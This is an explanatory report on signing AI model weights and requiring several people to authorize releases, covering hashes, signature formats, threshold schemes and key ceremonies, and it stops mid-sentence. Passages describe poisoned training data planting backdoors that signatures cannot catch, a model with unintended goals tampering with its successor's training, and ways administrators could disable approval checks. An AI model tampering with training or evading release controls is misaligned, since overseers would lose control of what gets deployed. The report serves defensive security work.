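# Signing Keys and Release Authorization for AI Models

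## What a digital signature can and cannot stop

A digital signature is a short string of data that someone computes from a file with a secret key. Anyone else can use it to check which key made it and whether the file has changed since. Software companies sign the updates they ship, and phones check signatures before they open an app. An AI company could go further and require that no model or model update runs until named people have approved that exact version with their keys. How much this rule would achieve depends on what a signature proves and which machines check for it.

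### Weights, hashes and keys

An AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. According to NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, the weights encode what the model has learned. Developers save the weights repeatedly during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. A checkpoint is an ordinary set of files, though a frontier model's weights can fill terabytes. Anyone with access to the files can copy them, and anyone with write permission can alter them.

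Comparing two such files number by number is slow, so engineers compare their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files. For example, suppose a toy model has the weights 13, 7, 30 and 5. A toy hash could multiply each weight by its position, add up the results and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. That gives 13 + 14 + 90 + 20 = 137, and the remainder is 40. If someone changes the third weight from 30 to 31, the sum becomes 140 and the hash becomes 43, so anyone who had written down the original hash would catch the change.

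The toy version is useless against an adversary, because the weights 11, 8, 30 and 5 also give 40. A real hash function has to make such matches impossible to find in practice. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for a hash function where nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, or two different inputs that share one. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 64 characters.

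A hash helps only people who got the correct value from a trustworthy source. An intruder who can replace the weights can often replace the hash stored next to them. Signatures solve this problem with a pair of keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that anyone may have.

Suppose the company's private key is the pair of numbers (143, 103) and its public key is (143, 7). To sign the toy model, the company raises the hash, 40, to the power 103, divides by 143, and keeps the remainder, 79, as the signature. A checker raises 79 to the power 7, divides by 143 again, and gets the remainder 40. The checker then hashes the file and compares the result with 40. The original weights hash to 40, so they pass the check, but the altered weights hash to 43 and fail.

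This is RSA, one of three signature techniques in NIST's standard, without its padding and with a number too small to be secure. It is easy to factor 143 into 11 × 13, and anyone who has those factors can compute the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, and their security depends on how hard those numbers are to factor.

A digital signature's protection also depends on keeping the private key secret. Companies therefore put important keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and signs with it internally. Software sends the HSM a hash and gets back a signature, but never the key. This makes the key hard to steal but does much less to prevent misuse, because anyone the device accepts as an authorized user can have it sign any hash.

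NIST describes signatures as designed so that they "cannot be forged", but that description needs a caveat as of December 2026. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms built to withstand quantum computers.

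The public does not know which algorithms are weak. The US National Security Agency did not specify them in its own warning, according to Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The best public guess may be the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda's, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. If so, the problem affects Ed25519 and P-256, both popular for signing software. Valsorda thinks RSA might serve as a stopgap and recommends moving quickly to ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard.

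Signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers can also have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though the attack affected no system in use. An approval scheme built today should probably start with a standardized post-quantum algorithm and include a way to replace it, because a machine that still accepts a broken algorithm will accept forged approvals.

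### From checkpoint to release

A model is usually released in stages, and a company could require approval at each one.

| Stage | Who runs the weights | Where the company could demand an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained checkpoint | The training team | Before the files leave the training system |
| Tests | Evaluators, usually on company machines | Before the test servers load the model |
| Internal use | Staff, and AI agents working for them | Before internal servers load it |
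| Paid access over the internet | The company's servers, which answer customers' requests | Before those servers load it, and again for each new group of customers |
| Open download | Anyone | Before the upload |
| Later updates | Whoever ran the previous version | Before the new version replaces the old |

Some companies also install the weights on a customer's own hardware. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* lists this "on-prem" deployment among five settings in which the research organization RAND says weights need protection. This arrangement is awkward for the company because someone else administers the machines that hold the weights.

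Internal use is easy to overlook because customers don't see it. AI companies already use their models to write code, and many aim to automate AI research with them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), point out that a model with goals its developers never intended would then have ample opportunity to tamper with its successor's training. An approval rule that starts at public launch comes too late to address that risk.

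Model files also change between training and use. Google's announcement of a software library for signing models describes a typical chain in which one team trains a large general model, another fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular task), and the result goes into an application. Different companies may handle these steps and pass the files through model hubs, online repositories such as Hugging Face. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so a signature on the general model will not match the fine-tuned one. Anyone who wants the new version approved has to request approval again.

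Even a single version may need more than one approval. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A signature on Astra's weights alone could not record that decision, because the approval would also have to specify the audience and the permitted use.

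Open download is the only stage the company cannot reverse, so any approval has to come before the upload. RAND (2024) observes that once a developer has made a model public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

### Secrecy, integrity, authorship and permission

People who call a model "secured" may mean any of four things, and a signature on the weights provides only some of them.

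Secrecy means that outsiders cannot get the weights. It matters because stolen weights are easy to use. According to RAND, a thief would need only two other things: the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) in 2024, and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. Signing does not protect secrecy, because a stolen file runs equally well with or without a signature. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends other measures to keep the weights of deployed models secret, including encryption, storage on secure servers and access limited by role.

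Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as ensuring that AI systems are "free from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise their behavior". Signatures help against some of these modifications. If an intruder trains a corrupted model and swaps it for the real one, the hash changes and the signature check fails. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints, verified at each stage of development, the most promising defence against such swaps.

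But they rank poisoned training data as a greater danger than swaps, and they cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Poisoned data corrupts the model before it is signed, so the company signs it in good faith and every later signature check passes. Google writes that signing during training and checking before every use "guarantees that each model user can trust the model", provided nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. That seems too strong even with the proviso, since well-guarded infrastructure can still take in bad data. The check establishes only that the user has the same file that the developer signed.

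A valid signature identifies the key that made it but not the key's owner, so it does not prove authorship by itself. NIST gives the example of someone who generates a valid key pair, signs a message and claims that the signer was the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, a signed statement from a trusted party that a given public key belongs to a given owner. Verifiers then have to trust the certificate's issuer.

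Permission, or release authorization, is a decision by the people entitled to make it that a particular version of a model may be put to a particular use. A signature on the weights doesn't establish permission, because a company might automatically sign every checkpoint to guard against tampering, including checkpoints it has decided never to release. Permission requires a separate signed statement, such as "the model with hash 40 may serve paying customers until March 31", and a list of the people whose keys can authorize a release.

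A model can have almost any combination of integrity, authenticity, secrecy and authorization. An openly published model may be intact and provably its developer's work, but not secret. A stolen checkpoint can be intact and carry a genuine company signature even though nobody authorized its use.

### The machine that checks

A digital signature is evidence of approval and cannot by itself stop a release. An unapproved model is blocked only if a machine checks for a valid signed approval and refuses to load any model that lacks one. That machine, or the software on it that does the checking, is called an enforcement point.

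The iPhone is an example of thorough signature enforcement. When the phone starts, its processor runs code that the factory built permanently into the chip. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, that code contains an Apple public key and uses it to check the next program before loading it. That program then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system. If the phone cannot verify one of the early stages, start-up halts and the owner has to restore the device from a computer. Once the kernel is running, it also checks apps. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* explains that all executable code must be signed using a certificate that Apple issued. The phone also needs positive confirmation from Apple before it first opens an app that a business wrote for its own staff.

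Macs are less strict. Under the default settings, apps from outside Apple's store need a developer's signature and Apple's notarization (an automated scan for malware) to run, as Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* describes. But a Mac's owner can override the block.

A downloaded weight file faces no such barrier. The developer may publish a signature that lets users check whether the file is genuine, but the model runs just as well if they skip the check. Google lists three points where a check would have to happen, which are when someone uploads a model to a hub, selects it for an application, or uses it as the starting point for more training. A hub could make the first check compulsory and reject unsigned models, but this would not prevent people from sharing them elsewhere.

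Whether a signature check can block unapproved software depends on who controls the machine. Apple decides what an iPhone checks, and the owner cannot easily change it. With downloaded weights, the person an approval rule is meant to restrain owns the computer and chooses the software, so that person can skip the check. Signatures on open models still help users confirm that they have the authentic file, but they cannot stop someone from running an unapproved one.

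Signature checks are more promising when a company sells access to its model over the internet. Customers send requests but never receive the weights, so the company can program its servers to run only models with a valid approval. However, the company also controls the check. Administrators who can configure the servers may also be able to turn it off, unless the hardware can prove to someone outside the company what software it is running.

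### A key was used

Even if the servers refuse unapproved models, a valid approval shows only that a particular private key signed a particular statement. NIST allows the signer to be a person, an organization, a device or a process. A build server that signs automatically produces the same kind of signature as a safety lead who has spent a week reviewing the test results.

NIST also says that a signature supports "non-repudiation", meaning that the signer cannot easily deny having signed. This is useful in a dispute, but it presumes that nobody else could have used the key. A thief might have the key, and so might whoever generated it. NIST notes that if a trusted party creates the key pair, the owner has to rely on that party not to pose as the owner.

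Much of a signature's value, where it has any, comes from the procedure behind it. Apple verifies each developer's real-world identity before issuing a certificate, and it reviews every app in its store to help ensure that apps "generally operate as described" and have no obvious bugs. The signature cannot provide more assurance than that review, which sets a modest standard. An approver can sign without reading anything, so the value of an AI company's approvals would likewise depend on what its approvers examined.

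A company can make its signatures somewhat more informative by giving each approver a personal key, so that a signature shows whose key was used and not only that the company signed. It can also include the hash of the test report in the statement that approvers sign, which settles later disputes about which report they had. Checking the signature cannot show whether they read the report, understood it, or felt free to refuse.

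## How model weights are signed and checked

A model release is a folder that holds the weights, usually split over many files, along with configuration files and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads. A change to any of these can change what the model does, so a signature has to cover the whole folder. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of open-source software, published a format for such signatures called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

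### Signing a folder

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format meant for models of any type and size. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains the reasons for the design. CoSAI is the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and others. Signing works like this:

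1. The signing program hashes every file in the folder, for example with SHA-256. It can hash many files at once, and it can cut very large files into portions and hash those separately.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into a fixed layout, so that the same files always give exactly the same text, and writes it as an in-toto statement, a common format for claims about software.
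4. It signs the statement and wraps statement and signature together in an envelope.
5. It adds whatever a checker will need, such as a certificate or public key, and saves the result as a "bundle", a separate file that travels with the model.

The model files themselves stay as they were, so the method works the same way for every file format.

Suppose the toy model's weights, which hash to 40, come with a configuration file that hashes to 12. The manifest is then the list 40, 12. Hashing that list by the same toy rule gives 40 + 24 = 64, and signing 64 with the company's private key (143, 103) gives 25. A checker raises 25 to the power 7, divides by 143 and gets the remainder 64, which matches the manifest's hash. The checker then hashes both files and compares the results with 40 and 12.

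If an intruder alters the weights so that they hash to 43, the second comparison fails. If the intruder also changes the manifest to read 43, 12, it hashes to 67 and the first comparison fails.

With a single signed manifest, weights from one version combined with the configuration from another will fail the check. Signing each file separately would be simpler, but every signature in such a combination would still be valid. Because the manifest lists each file's hash, users who need only some of the files can check just those.

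CoSAI recommends that developers sign a model as soon as its files exist, since an insider could alter it between training and publication, and sign it again at publication. It advises users to check the model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. Users should first decide whether they trust the signer, because an impostor's signature would otherwise pass. They should then check the signature and hashes, and finally apply any other rules, such as a ban on models in the "pickle" format, which can run hidden code when someone opens the file.

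### Whose key signs

OMS lets the signer choose which kind of key to use. The options differ in what someone checking the signature needs to know beforehand and in what an attacker would have to steal.

| Option | What the checker must already know | How an impostor could sign |
|---|---|---|
| Company key | The company's public key | Steal the private key |
| Certificate | Which certificate authority to trust, and the company's name | Steal the private key, or get the authority to certify the wrong party |
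| Hardware token | The same as for a key or certificate | Gain permission to use the device |
| Sigstore | The signer's login identity and who runs the login service | Take over the login account or the automated job that uses it |

A plain company key is the easiest to set up but the hardest to replace, because every checker has a copy of the public key and needs to get the new one. Certificates make replacement easier, since checkers trust the authority that issues them and the company can get a new certificate for a new key. Some companies run their own authority. A signer can also issue a certificate to itself, but this adds little to a plain key because nobody else vouches for it.

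Hardware tokens and HSMs protect the private key from copying. The OMS software can use them through PKCS#11, a standard interface through which programs request signatures from such devices. The signature looks like any other, so outsiders must trust the company's claim that the key never left the hardware.

Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how it signs a model. The training system identifies itself to Sigstore's certificate authority using OpenID Connect, the technology behind many "sign in with" buttons. The authority issues a certificate that links a new key to that identity and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a log, and the developer stores proof of the log entry with the model so people can check the signature long after the certificate expires.

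A thief gains little from a key that has already expired. The risk moves to the login, because whoever controls the account can request a new certificate. It also matters whose account it is, since Sigstore lets an automated job, which it calls a "workload", sign under its own identity. Sigstore's developers would like signing to happen automatically whenever a training program saves a model, and they recommend Sigstore as the default for every machine-learning pipeline.

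This kind of signing guards against tampering but doesn't record approval. An AI company that wants evidence of a human decision would also need a person to sign a statement of what they approved, using their own account or token.

### What hashing costs

Every full check requires reading and hashing the entire model. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) measured how long this takes and built software to speed it up. Their largest test model, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights and takes up 8.6 GB. Hashing it on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, compared with 34 seconds to save it. At the slowest speed, a 1 TB model would take about 50 minutes to hash.

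Much of the delay comes from the usual way of hashing, which processes a file in order and needs the result of each step before it can start the next. Sentry uses a Merkle tree instead. It cuts the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, about a million of them for GPT2-XL, and hashes many blocks at once on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until only one hash remains, after about 20 rounds.

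Gan and Ghodsi compared an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with a 64-core AMD processor. The fastest version of Sentry was 11 to 269 times as fast as the processor. The largest speedup came from GPT2-XL with the SHA3 hash function. The speedup for SHA-256 was smaller, at most 30 times on that GPU, because modern processors have built-in instructions for it. On an A100, a data center GPU, SHA-256 hashing of GPT2-XL ran 52 times as fast as on the processor. The signing step added only 9 milliseconds.

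These figures probably overstate the GPU's advantage. The CPU hashed each model as a single stream, which left most of its 64 cores idle. OMS already allows signers to hash files in parallel. GPT2-XL is also tiny by current standards, so any conclusion about frontier models is an extrapolation.

For larger models, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that SHA-256 hashing on an ordinary processor takes several minutes for a 100 GB model and possibly tens of minutes for one near 1 TB. They also estimate that a company with 10,000 model variants averaging 50 GB would need 50 to 100 hours to check them one after another. The last estimate is not very consistent with the others, since it implies that checking 1 TB would take only 6 to 12 minutes.

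Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs claim that using a GPU reduces the time to hash 100 GB from minutes to seconds. This claim is harder to assess than Gan and Ghodsi's measurements, but it is plausible. By their figures, the connection between a computer's main memory and its GPU carries 32 GB per second, so 100 GB could cross in about 3 seconds if the storage could supply data that fast.

Speed matters little for signing a release, because a company signs each version once, and even 50 minutes is short compared with the time it takes to train and test a frontier model. It matters more when servers load the same model repeatedly, because engineers may be tempted to skip a slow check or reuse an old result. Hashing on the GPU also has a security benefit. If the main processor checks a model and then copies it to the GPU, someone with enough access could alter it in between. Checking the copy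 that is about to run removes most of that opportunity.

### Who signs today

NVIDIA is the clearest public example of model signing. Since March 2025, it has put an OMS signature on each of its own models that it publishes in NGC, its online catalog. According to CoSAI, this made NGC the first major model hub to offer verifiable signatures at scale.

Other hubs were further behind in April 2025, when OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face did not show whether an uploaded model matched what its developers had meant to produce. Hugging Face's model pages may list a hash for each file if the publisher supplies one, but Gan and Ghodsi point out that readers cannot reliably verify the pages' contents. Sigstore's developers designed their software so that hubs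 could check signatures at upload and display the result.

Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Red Hat had people working on OMS, but that doesn't mean they sign their own releases with it. Signing removes the risk of a malicious hub altering a model only for users who verify the signature and know whose signature to expect, so CoSAI overstates the protection when it says that signing "completely" eliminates this risk.

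### Signed claims about a model's history

A signed manifest identifies the files that make up a model but doesn't record how they were made. CoSAI suggests that developers also sign provenance statements, such as "model X came from process P with inputs I, as attested by identity A". Developers could also sign claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a particular test.

A release approval could take the same form. OMS has a place for custom fields, but support for them had not yet been added when the format launched.

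Software developers already have tools for recording provenance. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of graded protections for the systems that build software, with a format for recording what they built and how. In-toto covers the whole sequence of steps in producing software. The project's owner specifies in advance who may carry out each step and in what order, and whoever carries out a step signs a record of it. If an AI company required its evaluation team to test a model before release, an untested model would lack the team's signed record, and a checker could reject it.

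Such records are only as trustworthy as the people and machines that sign them. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) try to reduce the need for trust by running each step in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to tamper with. The hardware can produce evidence of what software is running there.

Atlas hashes each step's inputs and outputs and signs a record of the step with a key generated inside the protected environment. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, which links the records into a chain from the training data to the finished model. A checker starts with the signatures and file hashes, then examines the evidence about the machine, then follows the chain back as far as its rules require.

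The Intel team tried Atlas on the fine-tuning of two small language models, BERT and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results. Atlas slowed training by less than 8% in preliminary tests. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that GPUs and other AI chips did not yet have good support for this sort of evidence. It is unclear how well the approach would work for a frontier training run across many thousands of GPUs.

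CoSAI expects companies to adopt signing in stages. At the first level, a company treats each model as a sealed package and signs it. At the second, it links signatures so that a checker can trace a fine-tuned model to the one it came from. The third adds signed claims about training, testing and compliance, and software that automatically applies a company's rules to those claims. An OMS signature on a folder gets a company to the first level. A release rule that depends on test results would need something close to the third.

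Companies at different levels will have to exchange models, and CoSAI recommends that the more advanced ones "gracefully degrade" their checks when a supplier offers only a basic signature. This makes sense for a company that wants to use other people's models, but it would undermine a release rule, because anyone could avoid the approval requirement by leaving the approval out.

### Signed models with backdoors

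The most serious objection to model signing is that a properly signed model may already contain a backdoor. The signature then helps the attacker, since it gives people a reason to trust the model.

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that this problem is worse for AI than for ordinary software. An expert can take apart a suspicious program and work out what it does. Nobody can yet do this with a model's weights, and no test reliably finds backdoors. Benchmarks can't rule out a backdoor because a developer can train a model to pass them. Semgrep sells security tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it notes that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model.

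Nor does size offer much protection: the 250 malicious documents in Anthropic's poisoning experiments were enough for the smallest and largest models alike.

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list poisoned data, vulnerable training software and attackers who replace a model with malware among the risks to open models. A signature on the weights lets users detect a replaced model. To address poisoned data, they propose that publishers also prove properties of the datasets they used. The extra computation looks manageable, at least on a small scale. When Gan and Ghodsi checked a small image dataset as it loaded, the check took 13% of the loading time on a GPU, compared with 41% on an ordinary processor. But a hash only identifies a dataset, so someone still has to find the malicious documents in it.

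Defenders of signing can reply that a signature narrows down when tampering could have happened. Suppose a company signs a model after training, and a year later a researcher finds a backdoor in the copy that customers use. If that copy matches the signature, the backdoor was there when the company signed. Investigators can rule out the hub, the storage system and the download, and concentrate on the training data and code. If the copy doesn't match, they know to look at what happened after signing. Provenance statements could narrow the search further by identifying the datasets and the training step.

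Signing also makes it clearer who is responsible for a model. Under CoSAI's approach, each user decides which signers to trust and can withdraw that trust if a signer's claims turn out to be false. A signature may clear a developer of changes that somebody else made later, but it ties the developer more firmly to whatever was in the files when they were signed. CoSAI's claim that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" therefore can't be true in general.

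These benefits mostly come after the damage, because signing does nothing to find a backdoor before release.

### How long a signature lasts

Signatures can also fail because of weaknesses in the mathematics behind them. In 2012, researchers discovered espionage malware called Flame, which Windows computers accepted as a genuine Microsoft update because it carried a forged certificate. The attackers forged the certificate without Microsoft's private key by exploiting MD5, an old hash function. Cryptographers had published two inputs with the same MD5 hash in 2004, but one of Microsoft's licensing services was still issuing certificates that relied on MD5 eight years later.

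The recent discoveries by Anthropic and OpenAI raise the question of whether today's signatures could also be broken. In their joint statement of December 5, 2026, the companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they did not mention digital signatures. They are withholding their methods. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule, and to finish critical systems sooner.

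Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said in a post quoted by Tsai that his company had received a briefing and that people should assume the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. If he is right, that would include ECDSA, the elliptic-curve scheme that Sentry uses to sign models. The joint statement does not confirm this.

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for federal agencies to finish switching to these algorithms from 2035 to 2030.

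Otto also reports that, in the same week, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of the replacement standards. Anthropic said the method does not break ML-DSA in practice, but that it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. This research is separate from the undisclosed weaknesses.

Anthropic's July attack on HAWK went further. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), it takes a few hours to run against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone can confirm that it works by recovering keys and forging signatures. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green argues that AI is getting good at breaking codes just as the world is choosing new ones, which could give people better reasons to trust the schemes that survive.

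This matters more the longer people will rely on a signature. An AI company that checks approvals on its own servers can re-sign its current models with a new algorithm and set the servers to reject the old one. It has to do this while it still knows which files are genuine, because an old signature won't prove that once forgery is possible. Open models are harder to move to a new algorithm because thousands of people may have the old public key and old checking software, and some will go on accepting old signatures for years.

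Hardware can also slow the change. The US National Security Agency has told organizations to identify equipment they cannot patch, and an HSM that supports only older algorithms would be in that group.

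## Requiring several people to sign: thresholds and key ceremonies

If one key can approve a release, one thief or careless employee can approve the wrong model. A company can lower this risk by requiring several people to approve each release. Engineers call this rule a threshold and write it as m-of-n. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three of the five key holders can approve a release, but two cannot.

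### Three ways to require several people

The simplest method is an approval workflow. Release software sends a request to the approvers, who log in to approve it. Once enough of them have approved, the software signs the model with a key it controls. Anthropic and OpenAI have described requiring more than one person's approval for access to model weights.

A company can instead give each approver a personal key. The approvers all sign the same release statement, and the enforcement point counts the valid signatures before it loads the model.

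With threshold signing, the company has a single signing key and each holder has a share of it. If enough holders work together, they can produce a signature that looks just like one from an ordinary key.

The methods differ most when an attacker takes over the account of an administrator who runs the release system.

| Method | What the attacker could still do | What the attacker could not do |
|---|---|---|
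| Approval workflow | Lower the number of approvals required, add a fake approver, or have the software sign without any | Hide this from people who keep independent logs |
| Separate signatures | Delete signatures, show approvers misleading information, or add new keys if the account controls the list of accepted ones | Produce a real approver's signature |
| Threshold signing | Disrupt signing, show holders misleading information, or replace the public key if the account controls the servers that check it | Sign with the company's key, or lower its threshold |

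An approval workflow is the weakest of these because the rule is only a setting, which an administrator can change. It still catches mistakes and stops an attacker who has taken over one ordinary employee's account. Separate signatures are much stronger as long as the administrator can't edit the list of accepted keys. The company can protect that list by requiring the current approvers to sign any change to it. No method helps if the administrator can switch off the check.

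### Splitting a secret into shares

Threshold signing builds on secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random number, say 3, and uses it as the slope of a line, f(x) = 7 + 3x. As with the toy hash, they keep only the remainder of each result, this time after dividing by 11. The first person gets 10, from f(1) = 10. The second gets 2, the remainder of f(2) = 13, and the third gets 5, the remainder of f(3) = 16.

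Two points determine a line, so the first two people can work out the secret. The value falls from 10 at x = 1 to 2 at x = 2, a change of −8. Since only remainders after division by 11 count, this is the same as a change of 3, because −8 + 11 = 3. The value at x = 0 is therefore 10 − 3 = 7, which is the secret.

One share by itself reveals nothing about the secret. The first person knows that the line equals 10 at x = 1, but some line fits that value for every possible secret from 0 to 10. If the secret were 4, for example, the slope would be 6.

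Higher thresholds use curves instead of lines. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019) gives a 3-of-5 example with the secret 6 and the curve 6 + 9x + 8x², again taking remainders after dividing by 11. The five shares are 1, 1, 6, 5 and 9. Any three shares determine the curve, while any two are consistent with all eleven possible secrets.

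The basic method cannot detect a false share. If the second person in the 2-of-3 example submits 3 instead of 2, the calculation gives 6, which doesn't look wrong. More elaborate versions let participants verify each other's shares.

The group can also replace its shares without changing the secret. A new line, 7 + 5x, gives the shares 1, 6 and 0. A thief who stole the first person's old share, 10, and later steals the second person's new share, 6, will calculate 3 instead of the secret, 7. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* describes how a group can refresh its shares periodically, so that a thief has to start again each time. This protects the secret only if the holders erase their old shares.

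### Signing without rebuilding the key

Shamir's method protects a key in storage, but if the holders combine their shares on one computer to sign something, that computer briefly has the whole key. Malware on it could copy the key and later sign anything without the holders. Whoever created the shares also had the whole key before splitting it.

With threshold signing, each holder computes part of the signature, and nobody puts the key back together. For example, the company could split the toy RSA key's private exponent, 103, into 36 and 67. To sign the hash 40, one holder raises 40 to the power 36, divides by 143 and gets a remainder of 92. The other does the same with the power 67 and gets 105. Multiplying the two results gives 9,660, and dividing that by 143 leaves a remainder of 79, the same signature the whole key produced. This simple version needs both holders, and protocols for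 rules such as 3-of-5 are more complicated.

With threshold signing, malware on one holder's computer can steal only one share of the key. If an attacker tricks the holders into signing the wrong thing, the company has to deal with one bad signature, but the attacker does not get the key. The holders can also generate the key together so that it never exists in one place, as Brandão and colleagues explain.

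The main drawback of threshold signing is that it is less mature than ordinary signing. FROST, a protocol described in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), is ready to use, but its standard versions rely on elliptic curves, including the two popular ones that may be affected by the weaknesses announced in December 2026. NIST is still collecting proposals. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), the agency asks for schemes whose signatures are interchangeable with ordinary ones, including for the post-quantum standard ML-DSA. NIST scheduled 24 preview talks for September and October 2026, with full submissions to follow.

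A company that wants to start now would probably do better with separate signatures. They work with any algorithm, and they show who approved a release, which a threshold signature usually doesn't. Threshold signing has an advantage when the machines that verify signatures are hard to update, because the company can replace its key holders without changing the public key.

### How many holders

Suppose a company uses a 3-of-5 rule and an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each holder, independently of the others. The attacker needs at least three of them:

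- Exactly three: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.113%
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.003%
- All five: 0.05⁵ = 0.00003%

The total is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key.

The company also needs to be able to sign. If each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, again independently, signing is blocked whenever three or more are missing. The same calculation with 0.1 in place of 0.05 gives 0.86%. Other rules strike a different balance:

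| Rule | Chance that an attacker can sign | Chance that signing is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Single key | 5% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 27% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.38% | 0.02% |
| 2-of-20 | 26% | Almost zero |

The percentages for individual holders are illustrative, but the pattern holds more generally. The 2-of-20 rule is far worse than a single key because an attacker can try twenty people and needs only two. NIST warns about this effect and against assuming that a higher threshold always means more security.

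The 3-of-3 rule has the opposite problem, because losing one key is enough to block the process. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elected its officers with a system that needed all three trustees' keys to decrypt the result, so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his key and the association had to void the election. According to heise online's *WTF*, the association changed the rule to two of three for the repeat election and introduced a defined procedure for handling the keys. The association accepted a greater risk of collusion so that it could still decrypt the result if one key was lost.

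These figures assume that the holders fail independently. Suppose all five approve releases through one web page, and an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over that page and showing them a false description of what they are signing. The total risk is then 1% plus 99% of 0.12%, or about 1.1%, and the page accounts for most of that risk. Moving to a 5-of-9 rule would cut the risk from compromised holders to about 0.003%, but the total would still be about 1.0%.

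The independence of the key holders matters more than their number. At the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, several people approved a theft because a tampered page showed them a harmless transaction. Holders who use the same model of laptop, or who report to the same executive, also share a weakness. Three holders who collude can defeat a 3-of-5 rule without any hacking. Giving approvers separate ways to check a model's hash would protect a company more than adding a sixth approver.

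### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. These signatures form a chain, and the key at the top is the root key-signing key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which is part of the nonprofit ICANN, uses this key about four times a year in a public ceremony.

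The root key signs other keys rather than addresses. Those keys belong to Verisign, the company that maintains the top-level list of internet domains. Verisign uses them to sign the list every day, as its *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* explains.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people for a signing ceremony. A ceremony administrator carries out most of the steps, and two internal witnesses check that the administrator follows the script. Two safe controllers each know the combination to a different safe, and a system administrator looks after the equipment. The other three are crypto officers, volunteers from the technical community who don't work for ICANN or Verisign.

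IANA has two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, each with its own seven crypto officers. Any three can activate the key, but IANA tries to have four attend in case one can't take part. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* also lists an outside auditor and a Verisign representative, and members of the public can apply to watch.

The ceremony runs roughly as follows:

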